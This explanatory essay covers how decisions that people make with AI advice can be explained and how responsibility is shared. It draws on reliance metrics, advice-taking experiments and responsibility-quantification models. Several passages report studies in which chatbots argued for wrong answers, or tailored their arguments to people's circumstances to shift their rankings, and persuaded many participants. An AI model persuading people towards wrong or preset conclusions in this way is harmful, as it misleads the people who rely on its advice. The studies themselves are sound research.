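# Explaining decisions that people make with AI advice

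## What a hybrid decision is and what it takes to explain one

A hybrid decision is one that a person makes after seeing a recommendation, score or prediction from an AI system. Doctors make such decisions when software marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray, and judges make them when a risk score comes with the case file. The AI advisor is the system, which may be anything from a points-based checklist to a chatbot, and the decision-maker is the person with formal authority over the outcome. Lawyers discuss much the same arrangement using the term "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the term as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision" and note that more than forty government policies in the United States require such human oversight or involvement. One purpose of involving a person is to have somebody who can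 give reasons for the outcome and answer for it. How well the person can do so depends on how the advice combined with their own thinking, which few organisations track.

For example, a physician examines a patient who may have a blood clot and puts the chance of a clot at 30%. The hospital's AI advisor puts it at 70%. The physician thinks again, settles on 55% and orders a scan, because the threshold for a scan is 50%.

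The 30% is the physician's unaided judgment, meaning what the decision-maker concluded, or would have concluded, before seeing the advice. Reliance is how much the advice changed the decision compared with that judgment, and experimenters have several ways of measuring it. The advice mattered here, since at 30% there would have been no scan. But the scan also depended on the physician's first estimate and readiness to move towards the AI's score. The physician moved 25 of the 40 points between the two estimates, or five-eighths of the way. Had the score been 60%, the same fraction would have brought the physician to just under 49%, and the patient would have gone home. A physician who began at 15% and moved five-eighths of the way towards 70% would also have stopped short of the threshold.

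### Explaining the system and explaining the decision

An explanation of the system describes how the AI advisor produced its output, whereas an explanation of the decision covers why the person decided as they did, including what part the advice played.

The provider, which develops or supplies the system, is best placed to explain it. Its engineers know what data the system was trained on, how often scores around 70% turn out to be right and, for some models, which of the patient's readings raised the score. The deployer, which uses the system to make decisions, is the hospital in this case. Its managers can explain why they bought the tool and what they told staff to do with the score. Only the physician can explain why they raised their own estimate from 30% to 55%, and they may not know how the system arrived at 70%. Even a complete explanation of the score would not explain why the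 physician ordered the scan, because a colleague who saw the same score but stayed at 30% would not have ordered one.

People also want these explanations for different purposes. The patient, like a defendant whose judge has seen a risk score, wants to know why the decision was made and whether to contest it. A court asks whether the physician acted as a competent physician would. An auditor cares less about one scan than about whether staff follow bad scores in hundreds of cases. An explanation of the system is most useful to the decision-maker before the decision, when they can still consider whether to give the 70% any weight.

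British guidance draws nearly the same distinction. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The guidance separates process-based explanations, which cover how a system is governed across its design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular case. The Alan Turing Institute also asks for an explanation of the decision. Where a person has a meaningful part in it, the Institute says, the affected individual should also learn how and why that person reached a judgement with the help of the AI output. The guidance has limited force. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code, and the regulator put it under review after a new data act became law in June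 2025. European law imposes firmer duties in some cases.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Suppose the scan finds no clot and the contrast dye harms the patient. Someone who knows how the scan came about may still not know who should answer for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart that help with this question.

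Causal responsibility means having made a difference to the outcome. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be a cause, not that it be the only or the most important one. They suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The 70% score meets this test because without it the remaining conditions (a first estimate of 30%, a physician willing to revise it, and a threshold of 50%) would not have led to a scan. The physician's willingness to revise the estimate meets the test for the same reason. Both the physician and the AI advisor are therefore causally responsible, and so is whoever set the threshold.

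Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit. According to Porter and colleagues, a morally responsible actor must have been a cause of the outcome, been able in practice to choose otherwise, and been able to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of some duty or standard of care. The physician could have declined to scan and knew that the dye carries risks. But if a sensible physician would have taken the 70% seriously, this one did not fall short and deserves no blame. Porter and colleagues argue that the AI advisor cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. If the physician is not to blame, the remaining candidates are the provider and the deployer.

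Legal responsibility means being liable in law. In the common-law tort of negligence, the patient would have to show that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Reliance can bear on causation, for example when the alleged breach is that the physician trusted the score too readily. The patient then needs to show that a more careful physician would not have ordered the scan. The hospital may have to pay too, even if its managers did nothing wrong, since employers can be vicariously liable for what their employees do. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, therefore treats vicarious responsibility as possible without any causal contribution, whereas Porter and colleagues list causation among the necessary conditions of liability. The two positions are compatible because vicarious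 liability still requires the employee to have caused the harm, even if the employer did not.

Porter and colleagues describe a worry that clinicians become "liability sinks", who absorb the liability for a faulty recommendation because they are the easiest to sue. Lay people, however, do not hold only the human responsible. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, participants assigned tasks, authority and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causal responsibility, blame and liability about equally to both. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) suspect that explaining the system draws more blame towards it, because software that displays reasons appears to act on them. They infer this from general research on blame and did not test it directly,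 but it is still a good reason not to treat an explanation of the system as an answer about responsibility.

### Why reconstruction is hard

Reconstruction means working out afterwards, from records, how far the advice shaped a decision. This is harder in practice than in the clot case, where the example stipulates the 30%. A real file might hold only the score, the order for the scan and a short note. And once the physician has seen the 70%, nobody can observe what they would have decided about that patient without it.

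Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, compare the decision-maker who used the AI with the "unaided decision maker". They count the AI as the cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Their running example is cancer screening, with invented numbers. Of every 1,000 patients, clinicians using the AI diagnose cancer in 320. They would have made the same diagnosis alone in 225 of those cases. In the other 95, the AI changed the diagnosis, correctly for 25 patients who have cancer and wrongly for 70 who do not. A file that held only the final diagnosis would not distinguish these three groups.

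Researchers can estimate how often an AI changes clinicians' diagnoses by having some clinicians read images alone and others read them with the AI, as Lehner and Yeo propose. Their numbers imply that the AI changes roughly one diagnosis in five. A hospital might learn that rate from such a comparison, but it would not learn whether the AI changed a particular diagnosis.

Adding the AI's output to the file is of limited help, because whenever the person and the AI agree, a reader still can't tell whether the advice changed the decision. Suppose a second physician starts at 60%, sees the same 70%, ends at 65% and orders the scan. This time the advice did not change what happened to the patient, but the file contains the same 70% score and scan as the first physician's. An override, meaning a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, is somewhat more informative. A physician who sees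 70% and sends the patient home did not follow the advice, though it may have raised the physician's estimate from 10% to 45%.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that a fuller log of the exchange would not solve the problem. They distinguish setups in which a person acts once, at the end of the machine's work, from setups in which person and machine pass the task back and forth. A long exchange leaves more visible steps, which makes the process easier to explain, but it also makes it harder to tell which step led to a failure, even when every input is on record. They call this trade-off unavoidable. Their argument is theoretical, and they may overstate how clear the human's impact is when the person acts only once. In the clot case, which is a setup of that kind, the physician clearly had the last word, but the file leaves unclear how the score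 affected the physician.

Asking the physician afterwards is an unreliable remedy, because people are poor at remembering which parts of their work came from an AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think up solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants had to identify the source of each idea and sentence. They had the most trouble with work done partly alone and partly with the chatbot. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone. With a drop that large, somebody who had been right 19 times out of 20 would be right about half the time. The participants also overestimated their own accuracy. Diagnosis differs from these writing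 tasks, but a physician who blends their own estimate of 30% with a machine's 70% to reach 55% is also producing mixed work, and may have to explain it much more than a week later, when a complaint arrives.

Knowing the outcome distorts the answer further. Lehner and Yeo expect that experts who look back on an AI error will be wrongly confident that they would not have made it themselves. They also point out that reviews usually follow bad outcomes. To illustrate, they assume that reviewers would document 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those found because of it.

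### Reasons that justify and reasons that produce

Suppose the physician's note reads "Scan ordered in view of recent surgery." The physician already knew about the surgery when the estimate was 30%, and the score then raised the estimate above the threshold. Surgery does raise the risk of a clot, so the note is true and relevant, and a reviewer might well accept it even though it omits the score.

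Philosophers commonly distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which the person acted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. Lower child obesity is a good reason for the tax, but the government may have acted because certain ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives. Likewise, the surgery in the physician's note may help to justify the scan without having led to it. Conversely, if a mistyped laboratory value made the 70% score wrong, the score still led to the scan, even though the patient's true condition gave no such reason for one.

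People can fluently give reasons to justify a decision whether or not those reasons influenced it. In the first experiment on choice blindness, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other one and asked why they had chosen it. They objected in only 13% of the swaps and otherwise, for the most part, gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The usual conclusion was that people have little insight into their own decisions. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran computer versions of the experiment with 64 participants and found evidence that many noticed swaps without saying so. Participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures even when they said nothing, and participants admitted afterwards that they had noticed swaps they had let pass.

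This result is mixed for reconstruction. A physician's stated reasons remain weak evidence of what moved the physician, since people will explain a choice that they know was not theirs. But if the physician does know what moved them, asking directly, early and without threat of blame may recover some of that knowledge. In practice, the question tends to come late and with a threat of blame. Crootof and colleagues warn that a person's explanation is little more than a "post hoc rationalization" unless they understand the basis of the algorithm's recommendation. The clot case suggests that even this understanding is not enough, because the physician could know exactly how the AI advisor works and still write down the surgery as the reason.

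### Four questions for any hybrid decision

Anyone who wants to explain a hybrid decision after the fact has four things to find out.

1. **What did the advice change?** The answer takes a comparison with the unaided judgment or with some stand-in for it, such as an estimate that the decision-maker wrote down before seeing the score, or the decisions of similar people who never saw one.
2. **What did anyone record?** A file with the 30%, the 70% and the 55% in the order in which they arose supports a very different inquiry from a file with only the scan. Lima and colleagues, who adopt a framework called reviewability, would have the records reach back to the choice to commission the system.
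3. **Who owed an explanation, and to whom?** Lima and colleagues borrow a definition of accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what they did, and a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. The physician may face several forums at once, and an explanation that satisfies the patient may not satisfy a court.
4. **Who bore responsibility?** The answer has to say in which sense, causal, moral or legal, because the physician, the hospital and the provider can each be responsible in one sense and not in another.

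## Advice-taking experiments: how far advice moves people and whether they notice

A hospital file may not record what the physician thought before seeing the AI's score. Psychologists who study advice avoid this problem by asking participants for an answer before giving them any advice. In this set-up, called a judge-advisor system, the participant is the judge, who makes the decision, and the advisor may be another person or an AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Participants decided in more than one step in 20 of the studies and saw the advice together with the question in four (some studies did both). Clinical trials have examined whether the order itself changes decisions.

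### From first estimate to final estimate

A typical trial has three steps.

1. The participant answers a question alone, for example by estimating a probability, and the experimenter records the answer.
2. The participant sees the advice.
3. The participant answers the same question again and may keep or change the first answer.

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

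weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the clot case, the first physician's weight of advice is (55 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 25/40 = 0.625. A physician who ignored the score would have a weight of 0, one who moved halfway to it would have 0.5, and one who adopted it would have 1. The weight exceeds 1 if a physician moves past the advice and falls below 0 if they move away from it.

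The weight of advice measures how far the estimate moved, not whether the decision changed. The second physician went from 60% to 65% and would have ordered the scan anyway, but still has a weight of 5/10 = 0.5, not far below the first physician's 0.625.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. If a physician starts at 70% and the score is also 70%, the score may still have had an effect, for instance by making the physician sure enough to skip a second opinion. When the advice is close to the first estimate, a small change can produce a large weight. A physician who moves from 69% to 71% after seeing 70% gets a weight of 2.

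A missing first estimate is the more common obstacle outside the laboratory. If the file contains only the score of 70% and the physician's final estimate of 55%, it isn't enough to determine the weight. The weight is 0 if the physician began at 55%, 0.625 if they began at 30%, and 45/60 = 0.75 if they began at 10%.

Even with a complete record, every change between the two answers counts in the formula as an effect of the advice, but people sometimes change their minds simply because they get a second look. Experimenters can estimate how often this happens by having a separate group answer twice without advice.

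### When the answer is a choice

Many hybrid decisions are choices between options, such as detaining or releasing a defendant, so a person can't move partway toward the AI's answer. For these decisions, researchers often use the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person ended up with the AI's answer. A physician who at first disagrees with the AI about 50 patients and changes to its answer for 20 of them has a switch fraction of 0.4. The measure excludes cases of initial agreement because counting them would make a person who reached the AI's answer independently look as if they had followed its advice.

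Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this idea a formal definition. Reliance is the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

reliance = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own recommendation)

Like the switch fraction, this probability is undefined when the person and the AI agree. It also requires that the person formed their own view and that the researcher knows it. Researchers can learn that view by having participants work through all the cases alone, then again with the AI.

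The definition is mainly useful for separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. Guo and colleagues compare the real decision-maker with an ideal one, who sees the case and both recommendations and always picks the recommendation with the better expected result. The appropriate level of reliance is the rate at which this ideal decision-maker follows the AI. A real person may match that rate and still do badly by following the AI in the wrong cases.

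For example, suppose that a physician and an AI advisor disagree about 100 patients on a yes-or-no question. The AI is right about 60 of them, and careful attention to the patients would reveal which 60. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI on those 60, overrides it on the other 40, and gets all 100 patients right. The physician also follows the AI 60 times, but it is right in only 36 of those cases. The physician correctly overrides it for another 16 patients and so makes 52 correct decisions, fewer than the 60 that would come from always following the AI.

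The physician accepted 24 wrong recommendations and rejected 24 correct ones, so telling them to rely on the AI less would not solve the problem. An investigator who counted only the accepted errors might miss this and conclude that the physician relies on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues would attribute the whole shortfall to discrimination loss, the loss from not telling good advice from bad, and none of it to reliance loss, the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The distinction is useful to an auditor with hundreds of decisions to review, but it helps less with a single patient, because the auditor can observe only whether the physician switched, and even that requires knowing the physician's first answer.

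### How far people move

Older experiments with human advisors typically found that people moved about a third of the way towards the advice, although moving halfway would often have made them more accurate. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate better than the reasons for somebody else's. The figure of a third is an average, so it is a poor guide to what any one person did. Everybody could have moved a third of the way, or one person in three could have adopted the advice while the rest ignored it.

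Recent experiments with AI advice mostly involve choices, so their results are not directly comparable with that third. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one of them, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.72% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. People who answered twice without any advice changed 3.97% of their answers, so second thoughts explain only a small part of the switching. The 32.72% is close to the earlier third only by coincidence, because it measures how often people switched answers rather than how far they moved towards the advice.

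Glickman and Sharot trained the AI in this experiment on the answers of earlier participants, who called slightly too many of the sets sad. The AI exaggerated this bias, classifying about 65% of sets as more sad when the true share was half. Participants who worked with the AI gradually took on its bias. Before working with it, they called 49.9% of the sets more sad. During the trials with the AI, they gave a first answer on each set before seeing the AI's answer. In these first answers, they called an average of 56.3% of sets more sad across all the trials, and 61.44% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

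Because of this drift, a recorded first estimate may not be an unaided judgment. A physician who writes down 30% before looking at today's score has not seen advice about today's patient, but may have learned from hundreds of earlier scores what a likely clot looks like. The weight of advice would then measure the effect of today's score but not the effect of the earlier ones. Half-second judgments of faces differ greatly from diagnosis, so any drift there may differ in size, but the experiment shows that the effect of earlier advice can be separate from the effect of current advice.

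Chatbots can argue for their recommendation as well as state it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions, most of them about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered those questions again. In one experiment the students never learned the correct answers. On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the student. Students adopted its answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 89% if it had been wrong in all four.

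Those rates are high partly because, for the fifth conversation, the researchers chose questions the students were unsure about. They estimated that roughly 40% would have switched by chance. In a later experiment, the chatbot had the harder task of arguing against correct answers that students held with an average confidence of 95%. When students got no feedback, a chatbot that had always been right talked 38% of them out of the correct answer, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 67% and 21%.

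The argument made a large difference. Across that experiment, conversations changed 42% of the final answers, while a message that only stated which answer was correct changed 17%. In another comparison, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors did so 65% of the time. So a hospital that replaces a numerical score with a chatbot may change how strongly the advice influences its physicians, even if both systems make the same recommendation.

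Surprisingly, students without feedback did not learn to discount a chatbot that was always wrong. In older experiments with human advisors, people sometimes did, for instance when an advisor's guess at the date of a historical event was absurd. Jones and colleagues suggest that a choice between two options provides fewer such clues and that a fluent argument may hide the rest. They also point out that prompt feedback is rare in practice. A physician who sends a patient home may not find out for weeks, if at all, whether the score was right.

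### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Judge-advisor experiments usually begin by asking participants for an answer, but some people would not have given one if left to themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people choose to answer, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to AI advice and others did not. The researchers did not record participants' answers before giving them access to advice, so the group without AI stands in for unaided judgment.

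They chose questions on which the advice would almost always be wrong. If the advice had been good, participants might have declined to answer less often simply because they were sensibly using a reliable source. In three of the experiments, some participants also gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
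|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from a live chatbot | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, prepared in advance | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | On request | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | On request | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | On request | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | On request | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | Automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | Automatically | 39% | 7% |

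In every comparison, access to the AI reduced refusals to answer by at least four-fifths. In the second experiment, though, among participants with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 28% without AI to 10% with it, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Having money at stake helped somewhat. Those participants asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44) and their share of correct answers with AI was 17%, but they still hardly ever declined to answer.

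The experiments isolate the effect of having an answer at hand, and the evidence for this effect is strong because it was large in all five experiments and persisted across several changes of design. They do not measure how often AI advice misleads people in general, because Marcoccia and colleagues used a model that was nearly always wrong about these films. When they tried stronger models, those often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

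In a hospital, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to order another test or call a colleague. In court it might be an adjournment. If a physician would have called a colleague but sees a score and decides at once, the advice has changed the decision a great deal. The weight of advice can't measure this change because there is no initial estimate to put into the formula. The file wouldn't show it either, since it would contain an ordinary, confident decision.

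### Whether people notice

Decision-makers may be unable to report how far the advice moved them, which would make reconstruction much harder. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, not a feeling or attitude, and describes it as typically unintentional. People may not be able to report what they did not mean to do. Trust is an attitude, and it is not a safe substitute for reliance either. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

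Glickman and Sharot conclude that participants were often unaware of how much the AI influenced them, and that this made them more susceptible to it. The experiment with faces makes this plausible because the bias built up slowly over 300 trials, so participants had no single moment of change to remember, as people do when they switch to an AI's answer.

Other experiments have found partial awareness of the advice's influence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with stock market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and all three companies were defensible choices. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their personal circumstances, such as job, income and age. The facts and the recommended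 rankings were the same for both halves.

The personal arguments raised the share of participants who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants who received them also reported more influence from the AI, with an average rating of 5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 in the other half. Yet Rahman and colleagues detected no difference in seven ratings of the AI itself, including its trustworthiness, its intelligence and the correctness of its advice. A researcher who asked only about trust would have missed an effect that participants could report when asked about influence.

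Participants were only partly aware of the AI's influence. Those whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards it (correlation 0.40), in part because they had more room to move. But they did not report significantly more influence (correlation 0.12), and they judged the AI's advice to be less correct. Rahman and colleagues also gave participants help in noticing influence that a physician answering a complaint months later would not have. The screen showed their first ranking next to the AI's during the conversation, the transcript stayed visible while they ranked again, and the question about influence came soon afterwards.

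Less experienced investors reported being influenced more than experienced ones did (5.14 against 4.29), and more of them changed their ranking (52.0% against 38.6%). The difference in ranking changes is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Feedback seems to bring what people say about advice closer to what they do with it. When students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned the correct answer after each conversation, they said they would be less likely to follow the always-wrong chatbot in real life than the always-right one (2.5 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). They also followed it less on the last question (61% against 95%). Without feedback, they still rated the always-wrong chatbot as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0), but they followed both chatbots equally. So a physician who says after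 a bad outcome that they never thought much of the score may be sincere and still have followed it.

### A correlation of 0.425

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compared people's attitudes to an AI with their behaviour. In the experiment, 208 participants assessed eight factual claims with the help of an AI that labelled each one true or false. For each claim, they chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Afterwards they rated ten general statements about the AI, such as whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. People with higher scores on these statements used the AI's verdict more often (correlation 0.425). The article describes the scores as a measure of trust, but Sun (2026), who includes the same experiment in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, interprets them as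 "subjective reliance".

The new name overstates what the ten statements measure, because none of them is about a particular decision. The behavioural measure is also weaker than in a judge-advisor experiment. Warren and colleagues recorded no first judgment, so a participant who already knew that a claim was false and then accepted the AI's verdict of "false" counts as having used the AI. The reported correlation is 0.425 overall but negative within each of the three groups. The groups had similar average scores and used the AI about equally often, so they could hardly combine into a clearly positive correlation. The most likely explanation is a sign error, but the figure of 0.425 calls for some caution.

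Even taken at face value, the correlation is moderate. Its square is 0.18, so differences in the scores account for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the AI. Using a participant's score to predict how often that person followed the AI would make the typical error only about a tenth smaller than guessing the average for everybody.

A stronger correlation would not solve the problem, because a correlation measures whether people who were influenced more also report more influence, not whether each report is accurate. Suppose three physicians let an AI change 20%, 40% and 60% of their decisions, but report 10%, 20% and 30%. Their reports correlate perfectly with their behaviour, yet each physician has reported only half of the true influence. Even if all three reported the correct percentage, their reports would not identify which decisions the AI had changed.

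Reports about individual decisions come closer to what a reviewer needs. Warren and colleagues asked participants after each claim what they had based their decision on. Participants named the underlying evidence in 67.8% of decisions, the AI's explanation in 51.8% and its verdict in 41.1%. These answers had some connection with behaviour. According to Sun, participants followed the AI less when they said they had used the evidence. But in the group where the "explanation" only restated the AI's verdict and certainty, participants still named it in about a third of decisions.

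People can use advice without it changing their minds. In the clot case, both physicians could truthfully say they took the score into account, but it changed only one physician's decision.

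## Calculating the human's share of responsibility

If people can't reliably report how much an AI influenced them, an investigator could try to calculate it from their decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a formula for this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their main example was a weapon that classifies targets but involves an operator before it fires. Governments often promise to keep a human in the loop of such systems, and Douer and Meyer wanted to measure how much that human contributes. Their formula covers only causal responsibility. It defines the human's share as the part of their behaviour that an observer could not have predicted from the machine's output.

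### Uncertainty before and after the advice

The formula uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about something they have not yet seen. Take a physician who orders scans for half of all patients. An observer who knows only this is as uncertain about the next patient as about a coin toss, and that amount of uncertainty is one bit. If the physician scanned 90% of patients, the observer could guess fairly safely, and the entropy would be only 0.47 bits. If the physician scanned everybody, it would be zero. With X for the physician's action and p(x) for the probability of each possible action, the entropy is:

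H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Now the observer learns Y, the AI's recommendation. The average uncertainty about the physician's action that still remains is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y). The human's share is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

human's share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose the AI recommends a scan for half of the patients, and the physician follows 90% of its recommendations to scan and 90% of its recommendations not to. Before learning the recommendation, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about the physician's decision. Afterwards, the observer has −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, so the physician's share is about 0.47. For a physician who follows 95% of each kind of recommendation, the share is about 0.29. The share is much larger than the rate of overrides because even a few unpredictable overrides leave much uncertainty about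 the decision.

The numerator also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the uncertainty about the action and the recommendation together minus the uncertainty about the recommendation. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) has a misprint that subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y). The misprint doesn't affect the example, where H(X) and H(Y) are both one bit, but it would give wrong shares where the two differ.

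The share is 0 if the AI's output determines the action, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of the output. A physician who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, while one who always did the opposite of its recommendation would have a share of 0. These values are correct as measures of predictability but odd as measures of responsibility, because they rest on the assumption that whatever the AI's output does not explain comes from human judgment.

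To predict the human's share, Douer and Meyer assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is and sees different evidence than the machine does. Such a person should rely more on a machine that is better at telling targets from harmless objects. In their calculations, the human's share falls below 20% once the machine's ability to tell them apart is more than double the person's, and is close to zero once it is more than triple. So an operator with full authority to override the machine may still contribute very little.

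### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions in two experiments in which students acted as quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether to accept or reject it. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square shown at the same time indicated a system's verdict. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

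In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that, working alone, they could do no better than the weak system. The other half could match the strong system on their own.

The second experiment had 30 students, who all did the harder task. Its two systems were equally good at distinguishing defective items from intact ones, but one used a different threshold. With that threshold, it missed almost no defects but also flagged 65% of intact items.

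Douer and Meyer compared the share that the formula predicts for an ideal user with the share they measured from students' decisions. They also asked the students to rate three statements, from 1 to 7, about how much they had contributed.

| Student alone | System | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
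| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The largest gap appeared when weak students used the strong system. They should have left nearly everything to it but contributed almost half. They performed worse than the system would have alone, so their larger share of responsibility came from interfering too much. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. Careless or inconsistent answers would also have raised the measured share, for the same reason a coin toss does.

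Students' ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured shares. That correlation is based on six group averages, so it is little evidence of whether individual students judged their own contributions correctly. The ratings also depended more on how good students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. A physician could similarly infer from a system's reputation that they must have relied on it heavily, without remembering whether they did.

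The way an organisation describes the machine's role can also affect how much people contribute to a decision. Douer and Meyer's original model can give the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve each action and to one who need only step in to stop it. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapted the model to allow for a difference and ran a similar detection task with 400 participants. People tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when the automation advised them. A hospital that tells physicians to "check the AI's diagnosis" may therefore get less independent judgment than one that tells them to "consider the AI's advice", even if both groups of physicians have the same power to override it.

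### Agreement without influence

The students saw the rectangle and the system's verdict together, so nobody recorded what they would have decided alone. Without that record, the measure can't separate the system's influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway. A strong student who never looked at the coloured square would be right 87% of the time, as would the strong system, so they would agree on about 77% of items simply because both are usually right. The formula would give this student a share of just under 80%, although the system had no influence. The actual students in that condition had a share of 60%, which is 40 points short of full responsibility. More than half of that gap would have appeared even if they had ignored the system.

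The problem should be worse in a hospital, where the physician and the AI often read the same image and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A physician who carefully reaches the AI's answer on 95% of patients has the same share, 0.29, as one who copies it on 95%. The weight of advice can distinguish them because it uses an estimate the physician makes before seeing the AI's answer.

In the formula's defence, Douer and Meyer meant it to measure the human's unique contribution. Someone who would always have agreed with the machine adds nothing to the results, which is useful for a hospital to know when deciding whether to pay for a second reader. But a disciplinary board wants to know whether the physician did their own work, and the formula doesn't measure that.

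### From an average to a single case

An average share is also a poor measure of responsibility for a single decision. The physician with a share of 0.29 follows the AI for 19 patients out of 20. If the physician overrides the AI for the twentieth and that patient then comes to harm, 0.29 greatly understates the physician's responsibility for the harm.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) addresses this problem, starting with a real loss. In 2011, a trader at the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trades. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring that warning was a serious failure depends on what else the staff knew and how often such warnings were false, and an average share of responsibility doesn't capture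 those details.

For single cases, Douer and Meyer compare three probability estimates: one from the person's evidence alone, one from the system's output alone, and one that combines the two. The human's share is:

share = distance from combined to system's / (distance from combined to system's + distance from combined to person's)

The method uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In the clot case, the estimates are 30% for the physician alone, 70% for the AI and 55% combined. The combined estimate is 0.132 from the AI's and 0.216 from the physician's, so the physician's share is 0.132 / 0.348, or about 0.38. One minus the weight of advice gives almost the same number, 0.375. The more elaborate measure also needs the physician's first estimate, which hospital files tend to lack.

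Douer and Meyer calculate the estimate that a rational person would have reached by combining their own evidence with the system's output. If the evidence and the output separately indicate the same probability, the human's share of responsibility is 0.5 by definition, whichever one the person actually used.

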